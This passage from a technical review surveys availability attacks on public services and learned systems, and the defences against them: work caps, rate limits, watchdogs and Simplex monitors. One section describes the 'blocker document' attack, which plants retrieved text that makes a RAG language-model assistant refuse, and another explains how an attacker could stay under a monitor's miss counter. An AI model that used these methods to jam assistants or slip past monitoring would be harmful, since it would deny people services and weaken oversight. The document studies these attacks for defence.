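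Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's adviser on cyber security, told the committee that none of these failures would have caused the outage alone. He also criticises IBM, in iTnews' *Geoblocking wasn't enough to secure Census*, for relying on one defence when it could have bought others from internet providers. IBM had rejected a product from Nextgen, partly because it needed four weeks to learn the site's normal traffic. Traffic in the weeks before a census is nothing like traffic on census night, and IBM feared that the product might mistake the genuine peak for an attack. Although this was a good reason to reject the product, it is a weaker justification for having no other defence behind the geographical block.

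Households could still submit their forms two days later, so the delay harmed them far less than a closure just before an appeal deadline could.

### A crowd that looked like an attack

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects public comments through a website before it changes its rules. In 2017, it proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster delivery. The FCC Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service (DDoS) Attacks* (2018) reports that at 11:01 pm on 7 May, the comedian John Oliver's television programme aired a segment urging viewers to comment, and that the website began to fail at 11:30. The next day, the FCC's chief information officer blamed the failure on several deliberate floods of network traffic.

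The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) from the FCC Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, concludes instead that the likely causes were a rush of viewers following the programme's links and flaws in the site's design that generated heavy traffic. The claim of an attack was "not based on substantive analysis" and contradicted the agency's own expert on the comment system. The FCC also hadn't acted as if it were under attack. It didn't report the incident to the federal cyber emergency team or follow its own procedures for security incidents. Managers had known that the programme might cover the subject but hadn't told the technical staff.

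This explanation is convincing, largely because of the timing, but the evidence couldn't completely rule out an attack. GAO's *Information Security* (2020), from Congress's auditors, reports that FCC staff looked for signs of malicious intent in July 2017 and concluded that they lacked the information and tools to tell whether there was any.

The FCC then improved the site. In tests that June, it became unstable with 500 simulated users at once, and by December it could handle more than 3,000. It had failed on 8 May at a peak of about 249,000 comments in a day, but on 12 July it accepted at least 1.4 million without a reported disruption. Extra capacity helps against both a surge of real visitors and a deliberate flood of traffic, so the agency could make these repairs without knowing which had caused the failure. But it needed to know the cause before it answered questions from Congress.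 The inspector general found its answers misleading and referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who declined to bring charges.

### The computers behind the portal

An attacker who gets into a government's servers can stop many services at once. Ransomware does this by encrypting an organisation's files, and the attacker then demands money for the key.

A ransomware attack disrupted Nevada's state government from 24 August 2025. The state's own review, as reported in San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, traced the break-in to 14 May, more than three months earlier, when an employee accidentally downloaded a tampered copy of a tool that technical staff often used. The tool installed a hidden way into the network.

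The Nevada Governor's Office's *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues* (2025) reports that state offices paused in-person services on the Monday, although emergency calls still worked. In KTNV's *Nevada hit by cyber attack, disrupting state services for thousands*, a man who relied on food stamps describes finding his welfare office locked. When he went back on Tuesday, it had reopened, but staff could process only paper applications and couldn't access online accounts. Another resident said the outage was leaving the family short of food, and a business owner was losing work because the state couldn't process a licence.

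The state spent about $211,000 on overtime and $1.3 million on contractors, and its insurance covered the contractors. Cameron Call, of the security company Blue Paladin, doubted that the reported cost included the economic damage from the outage. These figures cover only the repair and leave out the business owner's lost work and the family's missed benefits.

Rhode Island's RIBridges system, the state's central platform for benefits such as Medicaid and food stamps, is closer to a public decision system than a whole state network is. It also handled child care assistance and cash aid for needy families, according to PYMNTS's *Rhode Island Benefits Portal Hit by Ransomware Attack*. IBM's *Ransomware attack on Rhode Island health system exposes data* states that Deloitte, which maintained the system, reported suspicious activity on 5 December 2024 and found malicious code by 13 December.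 The state then shut the system down. Staff had to process December's benefits and January's payments by hand, which caused delays for thousands of families.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions took all its online services down at 9 pm on 26 November 2026. The department runs the state pension and Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It said it had detected suspicious activity, which it later called an attempt to gain unauthorised access (Freedom Bunker, *Britain's Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department*, 2026). Northern Ireland uses the same systems, so its online benefit services went down too, although telephone lines and offices stayed open. Two days later, several services were still offline, according to Head Topics' *UK Department for Work and Pensions confirms deliberate cyberattack took services offline* (2026).

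Regular payments continued. The department makes 2.5 million a day and clears them several days in advance, which gave people already receiving money some protection from the outage but didn't help anyone who needed to make an online claim or report a change. The department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments or couldn't update their details during the outage, but earlier penalties still applied. This account comes from the department's statements in the first few days, when it hadn't explained what the suspicious activity was and no inquiry had checked its claims.

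In Australia, Rhode Island and Britain, the operators shut down their own services as a precaution, much as a cautious vehicle stops when its path is unclear. An attacker might therefore be able to stop a service without encrypting any files, by faking convincing signs of a break-in. There is no evidence that anyone intended this in the three cases, and in Australia the false alarm came from a faulty display. A department that can isolate one suspicious part of its system would be harder to stop this way than one that has to switch off everything.

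Attackers can also take a system down themselves, leaving the operator no choice about whether to shut it down. On 22 October 2026, attackers encrypted the database of an Indian state's portal for services to businesses, and ETV Bharat's *TG-iPASS പോർട്ടലിൽ സൈബർ ആക്രമണം* (2026) reports that the hosting company couldn't restart it.

### Documents that make an assistant refuse

The published accounts of these outages describe failures of networks, servers and databases, and none describes an attack on a learned model that makes or prepares decisions about people. If Nevada had used such a model on the affected servers, the model would have stopped along with everything else on them, so an attacker who wants to close an office has little reason to study its model. The evidence that someone could directly attack such a model comes from laboratories.

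How an attacker can put a public decision system out of service depends on the kind of model it uses. A model that does the same arithmetic for every claim is hard to slow down. An assistant built on a language model is more vulnerable, because an attacker may be able to make it write far too much, as in the attacks on answer length described earlier, or refuse to answer at all.

Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an official asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents, picks out the most relevant ones and gives them to the language model along with the question. To measure relevance, it turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, q and d, and compares them, often with cosine similarity:

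similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing.

*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) introduced blocker documents, which exploit this search. One part of a blocker makes the document similar enough to a particular question for the software to retrieve it, and the other makes the language model decline to answer. The researchers counted a question as jammed if the assistant answered it before they added the blocker to the collection but not afterwards, so questions it could never answer didn't inflate the success rate.

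In the main tests, the software retrieved five documents per question. One collection contained more than 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, but size gives little protection because a blocker only has to be among the five documents most similar to the question. The researchers found the blocker's second part by trial and error, repeatedly altering a short text until the assistant replied that it didn't know. This took 160 rounds on average. With 32 variants per round, that would be about 5,000 test questions per blocker if every variant needed its own reply. An attacker would have to send these to the target, which might limit requests, or to a good copy of it.

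Whether this threatens a public body depends mainly on who can add documents. An assistant that searches only the office's own manuals is fairly safe from outsiders, but anyone can add text to applicants' letters, public comments or the open web, so an assistant that searches those is exposed. Each blocker also targets a particular question, so the attacker has to guess what officials will ask. Officials can still read the documents themselves, so an attack is more likely to slow the office than to close it.

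The attack may still be hard to notice. Designers often want an assistant to say when its documents don't contain an answer, so a reply blocked by the attack can look like ordinary caution. Staff could compare the assistant's answers with and without recently added documents, though this means running each question twice.

Later attacks, such as OverThink's decoy puzzles and the false alarms in safety filters described earlier, have used similar weaknesses to add computation or block requests. These are also experiments on models, and they don't show that anyone has stopped a benefits office this way.

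### Filling the reviewers' day

A model that scores claims usually sends the doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker can therefore overload the reviewers without disrupting the model.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 honest claims a day. Its model flags 5% of them for review, so staff have 50 cases a day and can handle 60. An attacker then files 40 false claims a day, all written so that the model flags them. Total claims rise by 4%, but cases for review rise by 80%, from 50 a day to 90. The backlog grows by 30 cases a day and reaches 600 after 20 working days. If staff take cases in order, an honest claimant flagged that day waits ten working days for a review.

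The attacker doesn't need any of the false claims to succeed and can abandon them once they are in the queue, so a filter that stops fraudulent payments doesn't stop the attack. Ordinary fraud can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The people who tried to fool ID.me's identity checks wanted money, but a suspicious case takes a reviewer's time regardless of the motive behind it.

To shorten the queue, an office under this pressure may be tempted to flag fewer claims, which lets more fraud through, or to reject flagged claims without a review, which denies honest claims. Adding staff avoids these errors, but new staff need training before they can judge doubtful cases, so an office can't add them as quickly as the FCC added servers.

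### Floods of plausible submissions

An attacker can leave the model alone and send many submissions that each seem to need a human reader. The clearest example of how many one campaign can produce is the FCC's 2017 consultation, which received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

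Two sources produced about nine tenths of the fake comments. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the attorney general's finding that the industry hired marketing firms to sign up real supporters, and that nearly all of the firms invented the responses. About 7.7 million more apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

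The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment if all the money went on them. Reading all 22 million comments at one minute each would take about 367,000 hours, or roughly 200 people working full-time for a year. Reading only the genuine comments, a little over 4 million, would take nearly 40 people a year.

The flood of comments didn't stop the FCC, which went ahead with the repeal that year. The attorney general's report describes the industry's comments as "cover" for that decision, so the campaign was an attempt to influence the agency rather than to paralyse it. A consultation is also fairly resistant to this kind of overload, because officials can consider a point once even if a thousand people make it. But a benefits office that receives a thousand appeals must decide each one separately, even if the letters are identical. The same is true of many requests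 for information and court filings.

Language models have probably made the problem worse in one respect. Officials can easily group copied letters, but a model can give each letter different wording and personal details at very little cost. The fake submissions to the FCC date from 2017, before such models were in general use, so they are weak evidence of how much machine-written submissions strain public bodies today.

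Machine writing is also a poor sign of malice. A tenant who has never challenged an eviction may use a chatbot to write a clear objection, and that objection deserves the same attention as one from a lawyer. If chatbots lead many more people to exercise their rights, the office has more work, but nobody is attacking it. A count of machine-written submissions would therefore overstate the number of attacks, though it could also miss false claims that people write by hand.

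A better test is whether a real person with a stake in the matter sent the submission. Most of the fake comments sent to the FCC would have failed that test, but the comment system wasn't set up to apply it. GAO notes that the system didn't store the internet address behind each comment, so officials had to match times in separate logs to trace one. Checking everyone's identity would help, but it adds a stage that can fail, and some people with genuine claims have no suitable documents.

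Filters make mistakes too. For example, a planning office might receive 1,000 genuine objections and 9,000 fabricated ones. A filter that removes 95% of the fabricated objections and 2% of the genuine ones would leave staff with 1,430 to read instead of 10,000, but 20 residents' objections would go unread, and those residents might not know it. If the attacker sent 90,000 fabricated objections instead, the same filter would leave staff with 5,480 to read, so filtering reduces the workload but does not limit it.

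## How can the work an input causes be limited?

A defender can try to recognise and reject malicious inputs, or can limit how much work any input may cause. Gu and colleagues call such a limit a work budget. It caps the number of boxes, tracks, tokens or similar items that a computationally intensive stage accepts.

Recognising malicious inputs works badly when a single miss can slow the system considerably. *AESOP*, the paper on attacking pipelines of several models, trained a filter on 900 ordinary and 90 attacked images and tested it on batches of 100. With one attacked image per batch, the filter caught it in three runs out of five, and the pipeline kept its normal speed of about 0.66 images a second. In the other two runs, the filter missed the image and the speed fell to 0.30. With ten attacked images per batch, the filter caught eight every time, but the two it missed cut the speed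 to about 0.18.

Sometimes there is nothing to recognise. In the split system that GateDrain attacks, the device sends about 46% of ordinary images to the cloud anyway. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, point out that an attacker who is free to choose his images can draw eight at random and submit one that the device would send on. The chance that at least one of the eight qualifies is

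1 − (1 − 0.46)⁸ ≈ 0.99

A filter that looks for altered pixels would find none, because nobody altered any.

A cap doesn't require judging whether an input is malicious, so an attacker has no detector to evade. If a stage accepts at most 1,000 boxes, it never processes more than that, however many the attacker creates. But the cap also removes data from legitimate inputs that exceed it, even when there is no attack. If 99% of ordinary images stayed under the cap, a vehicle processing 20 images a second would lose objects from one image every five seconds on average. These losses would probably cluster in crowded streets, where missing a pedestrian matters most.

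### Setting a cap that stops the work

The time available determines how high a cap can be. *Can't Slow Me Down* models the time for non-maximum suppression (NMS) with one term for comparing boxes, which grows with the square of their number n, and one for moving data between processors, which grows with n. If the deadline is D and the detector's neural network takes T₀, the cap has to satisfy

an² + bn < D − T₀

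where a and b depend on the hardware. Suppose a is 0.000002 milliseconds, b is 0.002 milliseconds, and the network leaves 12 milliseconds for NMS. The cap can then be just under 2,000 boxes, which take 8 milliseconds to compare and 4 to move. Doubling the available time to 24 milliseconds raises the cap only to about 3,000. A fixed cap also gives engineers a largest case to measure, which worst-case timing analysis needs.

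A time limit may not stop the computation. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) tested software that checks signed digital documents, such as proofs of identity. An attacker can write a document that takes a very long time to put into the standard form needed for checking. The researchers put a two-second timeout on this step in three programming environments. The calling program typically got control back after about two seconds, but the abandoned calculation kept a processor core busy for another 0.5 to 31 seconds. In one environment, the timeout didn't go off for some inputs.

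The software could also limit the number of steps, which does stop the calculation, but the default limit was infinity. An office that relied on the timeout alone could return error messages promptly while abandoned calculations piled up on its processors. A vehicle could have the same problem if it stopped waiting for the result from one image but left that calculation running alongside the next one.

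### Caps before and after a stage

An admission cap limits the items entering a stage, and an emission cap limits the items leaving it. The difference matters for non-maximum suppression (NMS), which *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides into four steps: filtering, sorting, calculating overlaps and removing duplicates. The overlap calculation takes the most computation, and a cap applied after NMS does not reduce it.

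An admission cap belongs between the sorting and the overlap calculation. If 10,000 boxes that don't overlap reach that point, the software has to make almost 50 million comparisons. A cap of 1,000 reduces this to 499,500. An emission cap comes after the duplicates are gone. If the software keeps only the best ten boxes at that point, it has already made all 50 million comparisons. (An emission cap can save work if the software stops as soon as it has kept ten boxes, but not if it finishes the whole list and then shortens it.)

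The EVADE tests in *Latency NMS Attacks* included an emission cap, a fixed limit on the number of detections kept after NMS. The paper reports that all three defences it tested, including this cap, mitigated the attacks. But the cap limits only the output of NMS, so this result doesn't show that NMS itself did less work.

Capping the number of detections per image only partly protects a tracker. SlowTrack, which fills a tracker's memory with phantom tracks, still worked when the detector passed on at most 500 detections per image. The cap has to cover stored tracks as well as new detections.

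### TrackShield

Gu and colleagues built TrackShield to do this. The tracker they protected, ByteTrack, matches tracks to detections in three rounds, beginning with the most confident detections. TrackShield puts separate caps on the tracks and the detections that enter each round. In the main test these were 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore never compares more than

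24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per image.

TrackShield also monitors for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in the number of tracks or a fall in the share that find a match. It uses counts instead of running times because overheating can also slow a processor. After one suspicious image, TrackShield limits the number of new tracks. If at least three of the last five images are suspicious, it deletes tracks that are new or poorly supported.

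The team tested the combination against SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, with a deadline of 50 milliseconds for the whole pipeline. (The pipeline took more than 33 milliseconds even without an attack, so a tighter deadline would have revealed little.)

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
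| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor and its responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps reduced tracking time the most, but with the caps alone the tracker still missed four deadlines in five. Tracks that the caps excluded from matching stayed in memory, so the software had to keep updating them, and many never expired. TrackShield met nearly every deadline only because the monitor triggered the deletion of these tracks. An attacker can't evade the caps, but the defence also depends on the monitor, and Gu and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to avoid triggering it.

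In ordinary use, TrackShield lowered a standard tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51 and made tracking about a third slower. The monitor has to be tuned carefully, because at a more sensitive setting it deleted so many real tracks that the score fell to 17.43 without any attack. The team also derived the caps from ordinary images of the same street scene they used for the test. A vehicle can't measure every street in advance, so its caps would have to be looser or would discard more real objects.

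TrackShield restores the tracker's speed but not its ability to detect real objects. Under attack, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real object positions and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 false positions but missed 12,047 real ones, or 99.8%. Deleting new tracks explains part of this, but the tracker still missed over 95% of the real positions in a separate test that spared new tracks. The caps admit detections with the highest confidence scores first, and the attack works by giving phantom objects high scores, so phantoms probably took most of the places.

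A planner that received this list on time could treat the road as empty. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but degraded result at least gives other safeguards a chance to react, but this is true only if they receive a signal that the result is degraded. The caps could provide that signal, because in the accuracy tests they cut off items in every attacked image but in only about 11% of ordinary ones. Reaching the caps in many consecutive images would therefore be a good reason to slow down.

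TrackShield also can't limit work that happens before its caps. BoT-SORT, another tracker, can run a neural network on every detection to recognise objects by their appearance. Under attack, tracking took 26.65 seconds per image without TrackShield and 10.94 seconds with it. The appearance network took about 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds, because it processed all the phantoms before the caps removed them. Another cap between the detector and the tracker would limit that work.

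### Training and input cleaning

A developer can also train the detector to produce fewer phantoms. *Can't Slow Me Down* describes Underload, a form of adversarial training in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. The researchers found that phantoms appear more easily in the background than on real objects, so the training concentrates on the background. They also worked out how many boxes each kind of processor can handle in time, and used that number to judge how robust the detector has to be.

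On a Jetson Orin NX, the training raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second, fast enough for a camera that takes 30 a second. Training is an alternative to a fixed limit on objects, which is hard to choose, according to the paper, because it can be high enough to let phantoms through or low enough to reject real people in a crowd. That objection is fair for a low emission cap but weaker for an admission cap set by the hardware, which may allow thousands of boxes. Training also isn't guaranteed to work against an attack the developer didn't anticipate, so it is better used before a cap than in place of one. The cap would then discard fewer real objects, because there would be fewer phantoms.

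Input cleaning takes less effort because it needs no new training. The software blurs, compresses or slightly randomises each image to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. *GateDrain* tested twelve such settings, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing. Without cleaning, the attack sent 99.9% of images to the cloud. The best setting reduced this to 85.6% when the attacker didn't know about the cleaning. When the attacker accounted for it while computing the changes to the images, at least 99.8% went to the cloud with every setting.

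Even without an attack, cleaning lowered the device's accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points. It also added to the cloud's load, raising the share of images sent there by up to 7.5 points, because degrading an image lowers the model's confidence.

Ma and colleagues got slightly better results when they tested input cleaning against their projector attack, SlowPerception. Adding very strong noise or severely reducing the number of colours made the attack almost ineffective, even when the attacker knew about the defence. But these settings also greatly reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary scenes, so a vehicle could hardly use them all the time.

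### Limits on a shared service

A service with many users needs to limit both the work each request can cause and the number of requests each user can send. A language-model service can cap every answer at a fixed number of tokens. If the cap is 2,000 tokens and each user may send ten requests a minute, one user can cause at most 20,000 tokens of output a minute. Without the cap, those ten requests could cause almost any amount of work. However, the cap also cuts short long answers that users legitimately need, and a reasoning model may use up its tokens before it reaches an answer.

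Operators often limit each source with an allowance that refills over time. A source can save up to B requests and gains R more each second, so in t seconds the service accepts at most

B + Rt

from it. The allowance should count the expensive work. In the system that GateDrain attacks, a limit on all requests would treat an image the device answers in 1.3 milliseconds like one that occupies the cloud for 27. Gu and colleagues therefore placed their limit, which they call Bounded Escalation, after the device has decided to send an image on. When the limit refuses an image, the user gets the device's own, less accurate answer.

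The team tested it in a simulated queue based on measured processing times. The simulation had 25 ordinary users, 12 of them logged in, and attackers who sent 25 requests a second to the cloud. Together, the users and attackers used all of the cloud's capacity, about 36.5 requests a second. The attackers spread their requests over 250 false identities, so each identity sent an average of one request every ten seconds, while the allowance was about seven per source. The table compares several defences by the 99th percentile delay of accepted requests.

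| Defence | Delay for logged-in users | Delay for all ordinary users | Ordinary requests refused, users not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per source | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Half the queue reserved for logged-in users | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Logged-in users served first | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three (Bounded Escalation) | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
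| All three, plus a cap on everyone not logged in | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-source limit had almost no effect, because no identity exceeded it. When the attackers used only 25 identities, the same limit cut the delay for logged-in users to 252 milliseconds. Serving logged-in users first protected them very well, but it shifted the whole delay to everyone else and made the overall delay three times worse than with no defence.

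Only the overall cap reduced the delay for all ordinary users, from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It did so by refusing more than half of the legitimate requests from people who weren't logged in. These users sent about 6 requests a second to the cloud, and the attackers sent 25. The cap admitted about 15 of these 31 requests, or 48%, and refused the other 52% regardless of who sent them.

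The attacker can therefore raise the refusal rate by sending more requests. If he doubled his requests to 50 a second, the same cap would refuse about 73%. People who aren't logged in would still suffer an availability attack, with refusals instead of delays. In this system they still get the device's answer, and the researchers estimate that accuracy across all ordinary users falls only from 89.7% to 85.5%. A claimant turned away by a benefits website, however, may get no answer.

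Most of the improvement came from the overall cap. In a shorter set of runs, that cap alone gave a delay of 94 milliseconds and refused almost the same share. The other parts matter when an operator loosens the cap to refuse fewer people. At about twice the original rate, the delay for logged-in users was 76 milliseconds with the full system and 1,623 milliseconds with the cap alone.

This makes Bounded Escalation a good choice for a service whose important users can all log in. It suits a public body much less well, because many of the people who need its services have no account yet, and an attacker who steals or registers accounts would get the protected treatment. The simulation also used one server and ignored network delays, so the measured times would differ in practice, but the proportional refusals would remain.

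### Discarding the excess

When work arrives faster than a system can do it, the system can discard some of it, which engineers call load shedding. This keeps the queue short but can lose data that would otherwise only be delayed. *AESOP* tested load shedding on a traffic-monitoring pipeline that finds vehicles in an image and then reads each licence plate. Ten ordinary images led to 6 plate readings, while ten attacked images led to 9,315, and the pipeline slowed from 0.578 images a second to 0.006, or nearly three minutes per image.

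Raising the detector's confidence threshold removed 40% of the plate readings but barely helped, because the attack produces confident detections. Processing the plates in batches helped slightly more, and with both measures the pipeline processed 0.018 images a second. The researchers then limited the queue between stages to 100 items and discarded whatever didn't fit. The speed recovered to between 50% and 69% of normal, but the pipeline discarded 96.1% to 96.7% of the detections, compared with none when the same queue ran without an attack.

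The paper concludes that such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. The test did not show this directly, because nearly all the discarded detections were phantoms and nobody counted the real vehicles among them. But if the queue discards detections regardless of whether they are real, the conclusion is about right, and the pipeline would read on average 0.2 of six real plates.

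*AESOP* proposes giving each route through the pipeline its own budget, based on that route's normal share of the work. A flood of false plates would then use up only the plate reader's budget and trigger a visible warning. The paper doesn't test this, and the plate reader would still have to discard most of what it received.

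## How do safety-critical systems cope when a function is lost?

Work caps keep a stage on time partly by discarding data, and they don't help when a sensor is jammed or a processor fails. Engineers who design brakes, aircraft controls and railway signals assume that any function can fail and decide in advance what the system will do without it. They developed their methods mainly for accidental faults, so some of their assumptions have to change when an attacker causes the loss.

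### How long before harm follows

Safety work starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a function can fail and the harm that could follow. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. One hazard was that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. The team derived 5 safety goals for the whole vehicle, then 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones for parts such as the sensors, the control module and the power supply.

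ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. An attacker makes the last two ratings unreliable, because he can wait for the dangerous situation, however rare, and a driverless taxi has no driver to avoid the harm.

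The analysis also produces a time limit. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) runs from the moment a fault occurs to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the requirement as

detection time + reaction time < FTTI

Suppose a steering fault makes a vehicle accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared, and the vehicle is 50 centimetres from the edge of its lane. It leaves the lane after one second. A backup has to take over earlier than that, because the vehicle keeps drifting until the backup has stopped its sideways motion. If the backup steers back equally hard, the vehicle drifts as far during the correction as it did during the fault. The backup therefore has to take over within about 0.7 seconds, when the vehicle has drifted 25 centimetres.

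Some faults leave no time to respond. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) gives an example in which even a very brief unwanted current through an actuator is dangerous, so the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is zero. The design has to prevent such a fault, because even quick detection would come too late.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog is a timer that a program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs and the timer runs out, the watchdog restarts the computer or cuts the power to whatever it controls. A heartbeat is a short message that one component sends to another at regular intervals, and the receiver treats a missing message as a fault.

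If a separate part of the perception program sends the heartbeat messages, they can keep arriving during a latency attack while the tracker works through thousands of phantom objects. It is better to use the perception result itself as the heartbeat, stamped with the time of the image it came from, so that the receiver can detect an old result as well as a missing one.

Monitors often wait for several misses before they react, since one late result may be harmless. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, points out that such counters lengthen the detection time. If results are due every 50 milliseconds and the monitor reacts after three misses in a row, detection takes 150 milliseconds. The switch takes another 100, and the total of 250 is well within the 0.7 seconds of the steering example. But an attacker who knows the rule can repeatedly delay two results and let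 the next one through, so that the counter never reaches three and the planner has to work with a third of its data. A monitor that reacts to any three misses in the last ten results lets the attacker delay far fewer results, but it also triggers more often by accident.

The watchdog can also fail. In the actuator example, this is dangerous only if it happens before the controller fails, because a working watchdog would have detected the controller's fault and disabled the system. With accidental faults, the order is a matter of chance, but an attacker would disable the watchdog first. The vehicle should therefore test the watchdog before each trip, and the controller should have no way to switch it off.

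### Worst-case execution time

A watchdog reacts after a deadline has passed. To show that a program will meet its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, the longest it can ever take. They can derive a bound from the code and a model of the processor, or run the program many times and record the slowest run. The second method is much easier, but the true worst case may be longer than any recorded run.

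Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, timed a small neural network that balances an upside-down pendulum. A protected part of the chip sends the pendulum's position to the network, which runs under Linux, and must receive a reply within 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 samples, the round trip took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest reply met the deadline by about 0.02 milliseconds. The network does the same arithmetic every time, so the variation presumably comes from the operating system and the communication. Nesti and colleagues note that software and chips for neural networks are generally designed for good average performance, so their delays vary a lot.

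If 10,000 independent runs contain no miss, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 250 replies a second, that still allows a miss every 13 seconds. More runs would tighten this bound, but only for conditions like those tested. An attacker who controls the workload chooses conditions the test never included. If a detector forwarded at most 200 boxes in every test drive, those drives don't show how long processing 20,000 would take.

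Testing with known attacks helps somewhat, but most attack studies find inputs that use a lot of computing resources without showing that no other input would use more. Gu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that has been proven or exhaustively established.

Scheduling can stop one slow program from delaying the others. In the pendulum system, the safety monitor runs every 2 milliseconds with the highest priority, the control task every 4, and data logging and display less often. A low-priority task on the same processor can't delay the monitor, however long it takes, unless the two compete for another resource, such as memory. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural network and the safety-critical tasks in separate virtual machines, each with its own share of the chip's cache and reserved memory bandwidth.

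Some aircraft use a stricter scheme called ARINC 653, which gives each program its own memory and fixed slots of processor time. If a program has 20 milliseconds in every 100 and needs 30, it has to finish in its next slot. The other programs keep their slots, so the delay doesn't spread to them, which is very useful when an attacker can influence only one program. The overloaded program is still late, though, and a slot is wasted when its program has nothing to do.

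### The Simplex architecture

Isolating a faulty controller protects the rest of the system, but the vehicle still needs a controller to steer it. The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them.

1. Engineers calculate the recoverable region, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can bring the system back to safety.
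2. The complex controller runs while the system stays inside that region.
3. The monitor checks the system's state at a fixed rate, and also checks that the complex controller's commands are fresh.
4. If the system reaches the edge of the region, or the commands stop arriving, the monitor switches to the simple controller.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the system is well inside the region again.

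For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues reduced the state to a single number,

xᵀPx

where x contains two angles and the speeds at which they change, and P is a matrix calculated from the simple controller's behaviour. The number is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The monitor switches to the simple controller at 1 and back to the neural network below 0.1. Without that gap, control could flip rapidly between the two. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network let it drift towards falling, and the simple controller took over and recovered it.

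The monitor has to check the vehicle's speed as well as its position. In the steering example, the point of no return comes when the vehicle is still 25 centimetres inside its lane but moving sideways at 0.7 metres a second. A monitor that checked only the distance to the lane marking would switch too late.

A single bad command can also push a system out of the safe region before the next check, so the monitor should act on the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time. Their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for accidental faults, but the experiments are weaker evidence about an attacker who has taken over the complex controller and can send the worst possible command when the pendulum is at the edge of the region.

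### Monitoring a learned driver

A monitor in a vehicle has to detect obstacles without relying on the learned detector that may have failed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a simple program that groups lidar points by their geometry. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 20 centimetres for b, it is sure to detect a half-metre box at 30 metres. A vehicle that reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 49 km/h. If it takes a full second to react, the limit falls to 43 km/h. The guarantee against collisions therefore requires a speed limit, which in turn requires a bound on the delay.

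The researchers tested the monitor in a simulator, using a learned driving model that they had made unable to detect one parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the model alone hit it in all ten runs, and the monitor prevented the collision in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the model alone finished every run safely. With the monitor, the vehicle finished only one run in ten, because the monitor had no information about lanes and braked for the obstacle anyway. Each run ended at the first full stop, so the vehicle might have been able to continue. When the monitor also received lane markings from the learned model, the vehicle finished seven runs in ten.

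Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use unverified data such as the lane detector's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane detector and obstacle detector are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. But this definition allows both to use the same cameras and computer, so one attack could disable both. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action 50% of the time, an unguarded obstacle fault does so 80% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor 50% of the time. If both detectors fail, the paper's formulas give a 90% risk of an unsafe action with no monitor, 50% with a monitor that ignores lane data, and 70% with one that uses it. The paper's guarantee does not cover such double faults, sensor failures, or moving obstacles in the vehicle's way.

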